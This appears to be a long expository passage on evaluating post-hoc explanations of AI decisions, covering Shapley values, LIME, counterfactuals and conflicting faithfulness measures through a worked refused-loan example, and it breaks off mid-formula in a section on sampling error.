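# Evaluating Explanations of AI Decisions and Answering People Who Ask for Them

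## What post-hoc explanations are and what can be asked of them

Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies score people with statistical models and use the scores in decisions about loans, premiums, jobs and benefits. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways nobody can follow by reading the model. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, such as the score behind a refused loan, that a separate procedure or the model itself produces after training.

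Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, contrast post-hoc explanations with directly interpretable models, such as a decision tree small enough for most readers to trace. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer an interpretable model wherever someone can build one. Nobody yet knows how to build one for large language models and many other modern systems, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

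### Five kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache get positive weights and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one.

A selected set of reasons names a few features without the numbers. US creditors have long sent such reasons to people they turn down, in a letter called an adverse action notice, which in practice lists no more than four. The wording tends to be vague. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a creditor may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

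A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000. Most later work looks for the smallest such change, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines a counterfactual as the "closest" alternative input with a different outcome. But Wachter and her co-authors thought several different counterfactuals might often help more than the nearest one, since the nearest may involve something the applicant cannot change.

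A similar-case explanation presents a past case that resembles the present one. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, describe the method as picking out the closest examples from the model's training data. In the IBM demonstration described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a loan officer considering a customer named Robert sees other customers like him and whether they repaid.

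A written account explains a decision in prose, such as "We declined your application mainly because of a recent missed payment." The sentence may come from a language model, or from a text generator trained on explanations people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that training on human-written explanations favours convincing prose and does not guarantee that the prose describes the model accurately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) extends the warning to current language models, whose fluent and persuasive explanations can miss the computations that influenced the output.

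In practice, people combine these kinds of explanation. A lender might compute an attribution, take its largest entries as the reasons for a decision, and have a language model write the letter to the applicant. The letter is then two steps removed from the calculation, and either step can introduce an error.

### How LIME and Shapley values work

Feature attribution is the kind of post-hoc explanation practitioners use most. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 71% had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 different techniques.

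LIME, the method Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced, treats the model as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the case by switching parts of it off at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, using only a handful of features and giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. They describe the original model's behaviour only near the case, and if that behaviour is highly non-linear even there, no linear model may be able to describe it faithfully. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, reject LIME for explaining credit refusals on related grounds. A refused applicant and an approved one can be very different, and a linear model that fits well near one may not fit well near the other.

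Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference in score between the case and a reference case, such as an approved applicant. Start from the reference case and switch its features, one at a time, to the values of the actual case, noting how far the score moves at each switch. Where features interact, the size of each move depends on the order of switching, so the method averages over all orders. With *n* features, the value for feature *i* is

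$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the full set of features and *v(S)* is the score when the features in *S* have the values of the actual case and the rest keep their reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on the same averaging, with an expected score in place of a single reference case. They also proved that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable, including that the contributions sum exactly to the output. The proof applies only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent, so it does not show that SHAP gives *the*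 correct attribution, though it is sometimes read that way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that the decision about absence is often the most consequential one in the calculation.

### A refused loan

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example that shows how much such choices matter. The procedure they follow, which Nair's team developed at the US bank Wells Fargo, compares a refused applicant with an approved reference case. The score is the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability that the applicant will not repay. A higher score means a higher predicted risk of default.

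The applicant differs from the reference case in four respects: a short credit history, high utilisation (the share of available credit already in use), a delinquency (a missed payment) and several recent inquiries by other lenders. The delinquency adds 3 to the score and the inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Short history and high utilisation add 4 together, but neither adds anything alone. The applicant therefore scores 9.5 above the reference case.

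The delinquency moves the score by 3 in every order and the inquiries move it by 2.5, so these are their Shapley values. The effect of credit history depends on the order. Switching it raises the score by 4 if utilisation has already switched, and leaves the score unchanged if utilisation still has its reference value. Four factors have 24 possible orders, and utilisation comes before history in 12 of them, so the average for history is (12 × 4 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 2. The same reasoning gives 2 for utilisation.

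| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if this factor alone matched the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | (not additive) |

A lender that reports the two largest contributions will send a notice listing the delinquency and the inquiries. (The figures suit the arithmetic better than they suit banking: a rise of 9.5 in log-odds multiplies the odds of default by more than 13,000.)

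The values add up to exactly 9.5. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that an exact sum shows that the allocation accounts for the chosen comparison, but not whether the comparison was appropriate. Nair and colleagues list several candidates for the reference case, including an applicant with near-perfect values, one with median values, and the nearest point at which the model would approve.

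Suppose the lender picks an approved applicant who also has high utilisation, but a long credit history. That person's score equals the original reference score because high utilisation alone adds nothing, and the gap is still 9.5. But both applicants now have high utilisation, so utilisation gets a value of 0 and credit history gets the full 4. The notice would list short credit history and the delinquency, and one of the two stated reasons would have changed even though the model and the applicant are the same.

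### Four questions to ask of an explanation

An explanation can be judged by whether it is true of the model, whether people understand it, whether it helps them do something, and whether it satisfies a duty, legal or otherwise. People often call an explanation "good" without distinguishing these criteria, but an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on the case explained. It is often confused with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of both whether the model was right and whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. Someone who knew the model well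 enough to judge would not need the explanation, so the answers measure plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is false, the judge is worse off because it is persuasive.

An explanation can be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible and distrust it when they don't, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights misdescribe the model every time. The case is artificial (a system that could detect the model's errors could simply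 flag them), but it shows that better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

A correct explanation does not guarantee understanding either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify a series of curves, with the help of highlighting meant to mark the part of each curve that mattered. The researchers had built the task, so they knew exactly how correct the highlighting was. When it was fully correct, participants predicted 69% of the classifications on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and many scored close to 50%.

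The loan notice fails at a different point. It correctly reports the two largest Shapley contributions and may well satisfy US law, which requires a lender to give its principal reasons accurately but not to describe how or why each one counted. Suppose, though, that the utilisation entry is a mistake in the credit file. Correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors would. Shanklin and colleagues observe that the notice gives the applicant no reason to check this entry. If the lender's cut-off is 6 above the reference case, this correction alone would bring the applicant down to 5.5 above it and turn the refusal into an approval. Removing only the delinquency would leave the applicant at 6.5, still refused.

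The lender could instead send the counterfactual, telling the applicant that it would have approved them with lower utilisation. This is true and much more useful to this applicant, but it omits the delinquency, which counted most against them by Shapley value, and the lender has a duty to disclose the principal reasons. Barocas and colleagues distinguish the purpose of principal reasons, which is to explain what a lender held against someone, from that of counterfactuals, which is to explain how to get a different answer next time. A lender with room for only one has to choose between these purposes.

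### Who needs the explanation, and how to test it

The answer depends partly on the reader. The affected person is the one the decision is about, here the applicant. Wachter and colleagues say this person may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result. The decision-maker, such as a loan officer, must decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. Arya and colleagues suggest that similar past cases would help the officer, while the applicant needs to know a few factors to work on.

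Developers and auditors care about the model's behaviour across many cases. Ribeiro's team describes a text classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on data held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. A developer can use that explanation to repair the training data, but a person whose post the classifier mislabelled could do little with it beyond making a well-founded complaint.

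For testing, most of the field still uses a scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, with three levels that differ in how closely the test resembles actual use:

- **Real people, real task.** Doctors diagnose patients with the explanation in front of them, and the researcher measures whether they diagnose better. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much an explanation written by a human helps. For the loan, the test would be whether applicants who receive the letter find the errors in their files.
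- **Real people, simplified task.** Lay participants choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or work out what change would alter the output. Such studies are cheaper and easier to control.
- **No people.** The researcher computes a stand-in for quality, such as how few features the explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this most appropriate once human studies have validated the stand-in, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

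A higher level does not always give better evidence. Faithfulness is about how an explanation relates to a model, so the right test for it doesn't involve people, and a study of real loan officers could not replace that test. Tests of understanding and usefulness do need people. Checking whether a duty has been met doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels, because it means comparing the letter with the rule, and often with the model as well.

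Researchers have mostly worked on the first question. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a much wider literature and found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Their keyword filter will have missed some, and the two counts cover different sets of papers, but there is little doubt that human studies are much rarer than tests of faithfulness. Practitioners are not clearly better able to evaluate explanations. In the survey of 34, nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality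 was a difficulty in their work.

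## Faithfulness: what it means and how it is measured

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a case. It does not depend on whether the model was right or its reasons were good. If a lender's model rejects applicants for a silly reason, a faithful explanation gives that reason.

The hard part is deciding what it takes to represent a model's behaviour accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted explanations to reflect the model's reasoning process, and pointed out that nobody had settled how to compare one reasoning process with another. Researchers had been testing whichever properties they thought a good explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind those tests:

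- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two nearly identical applicants with nearly identical scores should get nearly identical explanations.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. A tester can therefore remove the parts that supposedly mattered and see whether the output changes.

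They did not defend these assumptions. The assumption that contributions are independent is plainly false for the refused loan, where credit history and utilisation matter only in combination, but most of the measures below rely on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be measured by degree rather than judged yes or no. An explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so a determined critic will always find a case where the explanation doesn't match the model.

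The usual way to get one is to change the input and compare the model's response with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. Write *s*(*x*) for the model's score on the case, oriented so that a higher score supports the output being explained. For the refusal, that is the log-odds of default. Write *x*<sup>∖*S*</sup> for the case with the features in the set *S* removed, and *x*<sup>*S*</sup> for the case with only those features kept. In the loan example, removing a factor means giving it its reference value. If *H*, *U*, *D* and *I* (history, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries) are each 1 at the applicant's value and 0 at the reference value, the score above the reference case is

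$$s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I$$

This formula is the entire model. The applicant's 9.5 has two obvious candidate explanations. One is the Shapley values, which are (2, 2, 3, 2.5) for *H*, *U*, *D* and *I* respectively. The other is the single-factor effects, which measure how much the score falls when one factor alone returns to its reference value. In the same order, these are (4, 4, 3, 2.5).

### Correspondence: do the numbers predict the changes?

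One can read the numbers in an attribution as predictions of how far the score will move. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how wrong the predictions are:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *φ* is the attribution, and the vector *I* (unrelated to inquiries) records how much the tester changes each feature. The tester draws *I* from a chosen distribution *μ*. The first term is the change in score that the attribution predicts, and the bracket is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

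Changing only the distribution *μ* reverses the infidelity ranking of the single-factor effects and the Shapley values. If the tester replaces one factor at a time, the single-factor effects are right by construction, so their infidelity is 0. The Shapley values are 2 too low for history and 2 too low for utilisation, so their infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. If the tester replaces all four factors at once, the score falls by 9.5. The Shapley values sum to 9.5, so their infidelity is 0, while the single-factor effects sum to 13.5, so their infidelity is (13.5 − 9.5)² = 16.

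Replacing everything at once is also a very weak test. An attribution that gave the whole 9.5 to inquiries would pass it perfectly. More generally, Sarpong and Commey point out that any method whose contributions must sum to the total automatically passes a test of that sum.

Yeh and colleagues proved that such reversals are systematic. If the tester replaces one feature at a time, the single-feature effects are the optimal attribution. If the tester replaces every feature at once, any attribution with the right total is optimal. If the tester draws sets of features weighted by the Shapley kernel, the Shapley values are optimal. Yeh and colleagues rightly present this as a unification of existing methods, but it also means that someone who already favours one of these methods can find a version of infidelity on which it scores best.

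Faithfulness correlation, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), drops the demand that the sizes match. It asks only whether sets of features with larger attributions produce larger changes when the tester removes them:

$$\text{FC}(\phi) = \text{Corr}_{|S| = k}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

The tester fixes the number of features *k* and usually samples sets of that size, which adds sampling error. With four factors, one can simply use all the sets:

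| Factors removed together | Correlation for Shapley values | Correlation for single-factor effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.92 |

The Shapley values look misleading in the top row and very faithful in the bottom one. Removing only history or only utilisation changes the score more than removing any other single feature, yet these two have the smallest Shapley values. Readers would learn very little from a single faithfulness correlation reported without *k*.

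### Dependence and retained support: do the named factors matter?

For explanations without numbers, such as the lender's notice, *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that classify text, introduced a pair of measures. For a set of reasons *R*,

$$\text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the named features go, and a large fall is good, since it shows that the output depended on them. Sufficiency is the fall when *only* the named features stay. Here a small fall is good, since it shows that they support the output without help. (*ERASER* uses the probability of the predicted class where the table below uses log-odds. That changes the sizes but not the order, because one always rises with the other.)

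| Factors named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Utilisation, delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |
| Utilisation, inquiries | 6.5 | 7 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 4 | 5.5 |

The lender's notice names delinquency and inquiries. Removing these two factors lowers the score by 5.5, whereas removing utilisation and delinquency lowers it by 7, so the lender sent the wrong notice by comprehensiveness. The lender was right by sufficiency, because keeping only delinquency and inquiries leaves the score 4 short of the original, while keeping only utilisation and delinquency leaves it 6.5 short. The two measures disagree because high utilisation and a short history raise the score only in combination. Removing high utilisation therefore removes the effect of both, and keeping it without the short history adds nothing.

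The two measures disagree about which explanation is best, but they agree that some are bad. A notice naming credit history and utilisation does worse than the lender's notice on both measures, and one naming utilisation and inquiries does worse on both than one naming utilisation and delinquency.

A variant in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) counts only whether the model's prediction changes. With the lender's cut-off at 6 above the reference case, removing the lender's pair turns the refusal into an approval, and so does removing utilisation and delinquency. Neither pair alone is enough for a refusal, so the two notices tie. This variant is closer to what an applicant cares about, but it discards most of the information.

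Both measures also depend on how many reasons the explanation names. Curves avoid fixing the number in advance. For a deletion curve, the tester removes features one by one, starting with the one ranked most important, and records the fall in score at each step. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from the reference case and adds features in the same order, recording the score. Averaging over the steps gives

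$$\text{DEL} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr], \qquad \text{INS} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}s(x^{S_k})$$

where *S<sub>k</sub>* holds the *k* highest-ranked features. In this form, higher is better for both.

| Order of importance | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries, history, utilisation (Shapley values) | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| History, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries (single-factor effects) | 4.9 | 4.1 |
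| Utilisation, delinquency, inquiries, history | 6.0 | 3.6 |

The last order gives the best deletion curve any order can achieve, but it is absurd as an account of what mattered to the refusal. It puts utilisation first and credit history last, although the two play exactly the same part in the model. Once utilisation is gone, removing history has no further effect on the score, so leaving history until the end brings the score down fastest. The same order does badly on insertion.

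### What happens when someone removes a feature

All of these measures require the model to score cases that nobody submitted, some of which could not exist. Nair and colleagues illustrate their procedure with simulated credit-card data in which one refused applicant has four accounts past due in the last twelve months and two in the last six. Setting only the twelve-month count to its reference value of zero creates an impossible applicant, with two accounts past due in the last six months but none in the last twelve. The model will still produce a score, but it never learned from anyone like that, so the score may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of the count. Shapley values also use cases that mix an applicant's values with reference values, so the problem can affect the explanation as well as the test.

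Nair and colleagues recommend treating strongly correlated features as one factor and switching them together, which can change the reasons given in the notice. When features are treated separately, this applicant's two largest contributions, 1.85 and 1.71, both come from measures of delinquency. After grouping, delinquency contributes 4.48 and the age of the applicant's credit comes second at 1.79, so a notice with room for two reasons would now mention credit age.

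For images and text, where grouping is harder, researchers have tried less disruptive ways of removing parts of the input. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that partially alter words instead of deleting them, because earlier work had found that deletion gives inaccurate results. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for comparing the case only with inputs that resemble the training data.

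Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the problem can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took a standard image classifier with 76.7% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with a constant colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new model on images altered in the same way, and it reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the images had therefore survived, and most of the first model's drop in accuracy came from testing it on images unlike those it was trained on.

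In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", the tester takes every training and test case, removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model from scratch on the altered data, and measures how far accuracy falls. One check of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. When a ranking put all 12 useless features first, removing them without retraining lowered accuracy early, which made the ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy held until the tester began removing the useful features. On real images, several popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

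ROAR fixes the mismatch between training and test data, but the tester no longer evaluates the model that the method explained. If a lender removed utilisation from its files and retrained, the new model could get much the same information from balances. Accuracy would barely change, and utilisation would look unimportant even though the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and recommend removing several different fractions of the features, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last feature in a redundant set is removed. ROAR also scores an explanation method over a whole dataset, so the lender cannot use it to check whether a particular letter was accurate.

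A more basic problem is that the ROAR result can improve even when an explanation gains no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps for images. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, and a missing clump hides more of an object than the same number of scattered pixels. In a test on bird photographs that chose the pixels to remove without using the model, a retrained model had 71% accuracy when half of each image was removed as randomly scattered pixels, but 28% when the same amount was removed as one randomly placed block.

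A successor called ROAD addresses another leak, in which the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class (*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, 2026). ROAD fills the region with plausible values and skips the retraining. Song and colleagues found the same bias in ROAD in 78 of 81 comparisons. A good ROAR or ROAD score is therefore weak evidence that a method describes the model, though failing to beat a random ranking still counts against a method.

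### The argument that faithfulness is incompletely specified

So the measures disagree, and better removal would not make the disagreement go away. Shanklin and colleagues offer an account of why. They describe a measure of faithfulness by three choices:

- **Comparisons.** Which altered inputs does the tester compare with the case?
- **Assessment.** What response from the model counts in the explanation's favour?
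- **Aggregation.** How does the tester combine the results into one score?

They rewrote eight published measures in these terms without changing how each one ranks explanations. Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve use the same assessment (the score should fall) and differ only in which removals they compare. Faithfulness correlation and infidelity can use the same removals, but correlation ignores scale. Multiplying all the Shapley values by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but makes the infidelity very large.

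Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model's behaviour is correct.
2. Nobody can assess accuracy without a definite claim to assess.
3. Attributions and lists of reasons do not fix their own claims. A list might mean that the refusal depended on these factors, or that these factors were enough for it. An attribution might predict changes in the score, rank the factors, or just pick out the top few.
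4. So the requirement to be faithful does not by itself determine a measure.
5. What settles the claim is what people use the explanation for. Anyone who chooses a measure therefore has to justify it by that use.

The first two premises seem hard to deny. The argument depends mostly on the third, and the loan example supports it, because "delinquency and inquiries" is a good answer if the question is what was enough to produce most of the score, but a worse one if the question is what the score depended on.

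*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* examined text classifiers in which one part selects some words and a second part makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second part provably used nothing else. But the first part could make the decision itself and encode it in the selection, for instance by choosing words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for another. A separate classifier trained only on the positions of the selected words predicted the decisions of two such systems on a four-way news task 41% and 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. Although this does not prove that the systems used such a code, it shows that "the model used only these words" can be true even when readers would be wrong to infer that the meaning of the words led to the decision.

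The fifth premise needs more care, because a use can settle the claim but won't always do so. A letter to an applicant has to deter discrimination, help the applicant improve and help them spot errors, and these uses may call for different claims. Shanklin and colleagues accept this, and their case study ends with one choice largely justified and another still open.

Shanklin and colleagues also reject two other diagnoses of the disagreement. The first is measurement error, meaning that every measure is a noisy reading of the same quantity. This can't be the complete account, because the figures above for the loan are all exact and still conflict. The second is that researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness. They reply that all eight measures use the same standard, the model's scores on the case and on altered versions of it. This reply is weaker than it looks, because their framework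 includes only measures that work that way. They leave out ROAR because it changes the model.

### The bank's procedure for credit notices

The case study is the Wells Fargo procedure, which names the factors with the largest Shapley values. Nobody at the bank proposed it as a measure of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it contains one. For notices of a fixed length, choosing the largest Shapley values is equivalent to choosing the notice with the highest value of

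$$\text{Corr}_{S \sim \kappa}\Bigl(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\; \frac{|N \cap S|}{k}\Bigr)$$

where *N* is the set of *k* factors in the notice and *κ* is the Shapley kernel, which for four factors gives each set of one or three twice the weight of each pair. In words, a notice does well if the score tends to fall further when the tester replaces more of the factors it names. On the loan this comes to 0.69 for delinquency and inquiries, 0.60 for utilisation and delinquency, and 0.43 for history and utilisation. The bank's procedure picks the first of these.

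To judge whether that is the right measure for a credit notice, Shanklin and colleagues consider what the explanation is meant to explain, what the rules require, and what purposes the notice serves.

The reference case should be someone who was approved, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them. Someone near the cut-off is a better reference than an ideal customer, because an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how they fell short of the standard. The official US guidance gives weaker support for this choice. One of its two example methods compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, but the other compares them with the average of *all* applicants.

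The choice of reference makes a practical difference. Nair and colleagues give an example in which the reference applicant has a predicted default probability of 1.6% and the cut-off is 25%. One refused applicant, with a probability of 29.4%, is 3.24 above the reference in log-odds but only 0.22 above the cut-off. To reach the cut-off, that applicant would have needed to close only about 7% of the gap that the Shapley values divide up.

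In this loan example, a reference near the cut-off would change the reasons given in the notice. The approved profiles closest to the cut-off of 6 score 5.5. One applicant with that score has a delinquency and several inquiries, but a long credit history and low utilisation. The refused applicant differs from that person only in credit history and utilisation, which get 2 each, so the notice would list those two instead of the two original reasons. If the approved applicant also had high utilisation, the score would still be 5.5, but credit history would again get the whole 4. Choosing a reference near the cut-off therefore narrows the options but does not determine which reference to use.

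When two factors interact, Shapley values divide their joint effect between them instead of counting it in full towards both. This makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but the rules do not specify that meaning. However, the purpose of helping applicants correct errors favours counting the joint effect in full towards both factors, as the example of the mistaken utilisation entry showed.

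Ranking factors by their single-factor effects does not always work either. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if *either* of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one changes nothing, so each has a single-factor effect of zero and neither would appear in the notice. Shapley values split this penalty evenly, but they also split it evenly when the penalty requires both factors. An applicant given Shapley values of 2 for history and 2 for utilisation therefore cannot tell whether they need to fix one or both.

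Another limitation of grouping features, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out, is that a large contribution from a revolving credit group does not show whether the notice should mention high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

### Could one measure simply be correct?

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge in *DeepFaith*. They blame conflicting results on the lack of a ground truth and propose using a single attribution that does best on ten measures at once, including infidelity, faithfulness correlation and the deletion and insertion curves, as that ground truth. If such an attribution existed, nobody would need to choose between the ten measures.

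Their proof assumes an attribution whose sums track the effect of removing features as well as possible for every collection of feature sets. No such attribution exists for the loan. Removing utilisation lowers the score more than removing delinquency does (4 against 3), so utilisation needs the larger number. Removing history lowers it more than removing inquiries does (4 against 2.5), so history needs a larger number than inquiries. History and utilisation must therefore have a larger sum than delinquency and inquiries. But removing history and utilisation together lowers the score by 4, and removing delinquency and inquiries together lowers it by 5.5, so the first pair must have the smaller sum. The interaction between history and utilisation is enough to create this contradiction, so no four numbers can satisfy both conditions.

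Guo and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the ideal attribution instead of computing it. Across 12 tasks, the network had the best overall results on the ten measures, so it may be a useful compromise. But they also used those measures to select the explanations it was trained on, so its results are not independent evidence that its explanations are correct.

The measures can conflict even when the model is fully known, as they do for the loan model, which is a one-line formula. Knowing everything about a model does not determine which four numbers, or which two reasons, should represent it. *XAI-Units* (2025) takes the common view that there is no absolute measure of quality because ground-truth attributions are missing, but more knowledge of the loan model would not resolve the conflict.

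The loan example also shows the limit of Shanklin and colleagues' argument. Someone could explain the loan by listing three effects: 4 for short history and high utilisation together, 3 for the delinquency, and 2.5 for the inquiries. That explanation exactly predicts the result of every possible removal, so the choice of removals no longer matters. Prediction-based measures conflict when an explanation's form is too limited to capture all of the model's behaviour, and choosing between them means choosing what to leave out. A letter with room for four reasons has to omit some of the behaviour of a model with hundreds of interacting inputs.

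Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, agree that correctness should depend on the use, but want researchers to define the problem formally before they design a method. They object that popular methods attribute importance to features that are statistically independent of what the model predicts. Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. If the model uses such a feature, an explanation that reports it is faithful, but it would mislead somebody trying to learn what causes default.

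The hardest objection for Shanklin and colleagues to answer is that behaviour may be the wrong standard altogether. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes explanations of image classifiers that the researchers optimised for a good insertion curve. The score stayed high even after they disabled the internal features that had supported the original prediction, so the highlighted pixels could restore the output by a different internal route. Such an explanation is excellent by a behavioural standard but wrong about the computation. An engineer who wants to repair the model has good reason to insist that explanations match the computation. The behavioural standard seems right for a refused applicant, because the applicant can correct or change only the model's inputs.

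## Statistical tests of an explanation method

The loan calculations so far have been exact, because four factors can be ordered in only 24 ways. Twenty features can be ordered in more than two million trillion ways, so software for Shapley values usually averages over a random sample of orders. Researchers also score explanation methods on a sample of cases. Either sample can be misleading by chance, and a faulty test can mislead however large the sample is, as ROAR did when blurring the maps improved their scores.

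### Sampling error in attributions

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orderings of the features and average each feature's contribution over them. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that these estimates are right on average and that their error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

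In the loan example, sampling can go wrong only for credit history and utilisation, since whichever of them switches second adds 4 and the other adds 0. Suppose the software samples *T* orders and history switches second in *K* of them. The estimate for history is 4*K*/*T*, and it wrongly overtakes the inquiries, which always add 2.5, if

$$\frac{4K}{T} > 2.5, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad K > 0.625\,T$$

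*K* behaves like the number of heads in *T* tosses of a fair coin. With 16 orders, history overtakes the inquiries if there are at least 11 heads, which happens in 6,885 of the 65,536 possible sequences, or 10.5%. Utilisation overtakes them if there are at least 11 tails, which is equally likely and can't happen in the same run. So in 21% of runs, one of the two overtakes the inquiries and the notice names it instead. Another 24% of runs end in an exact tie, and the notice then depends on how the software breaks ties. With 100 orders, overtaking requires at least 63 heads or at least 63 tails, which happens in about 1% of runs.

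The number of orders needed depends on the gap between the two values and on how much the contributions vary. For two features sampled separately, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give the number of samples for each as

$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\phi_i - \phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

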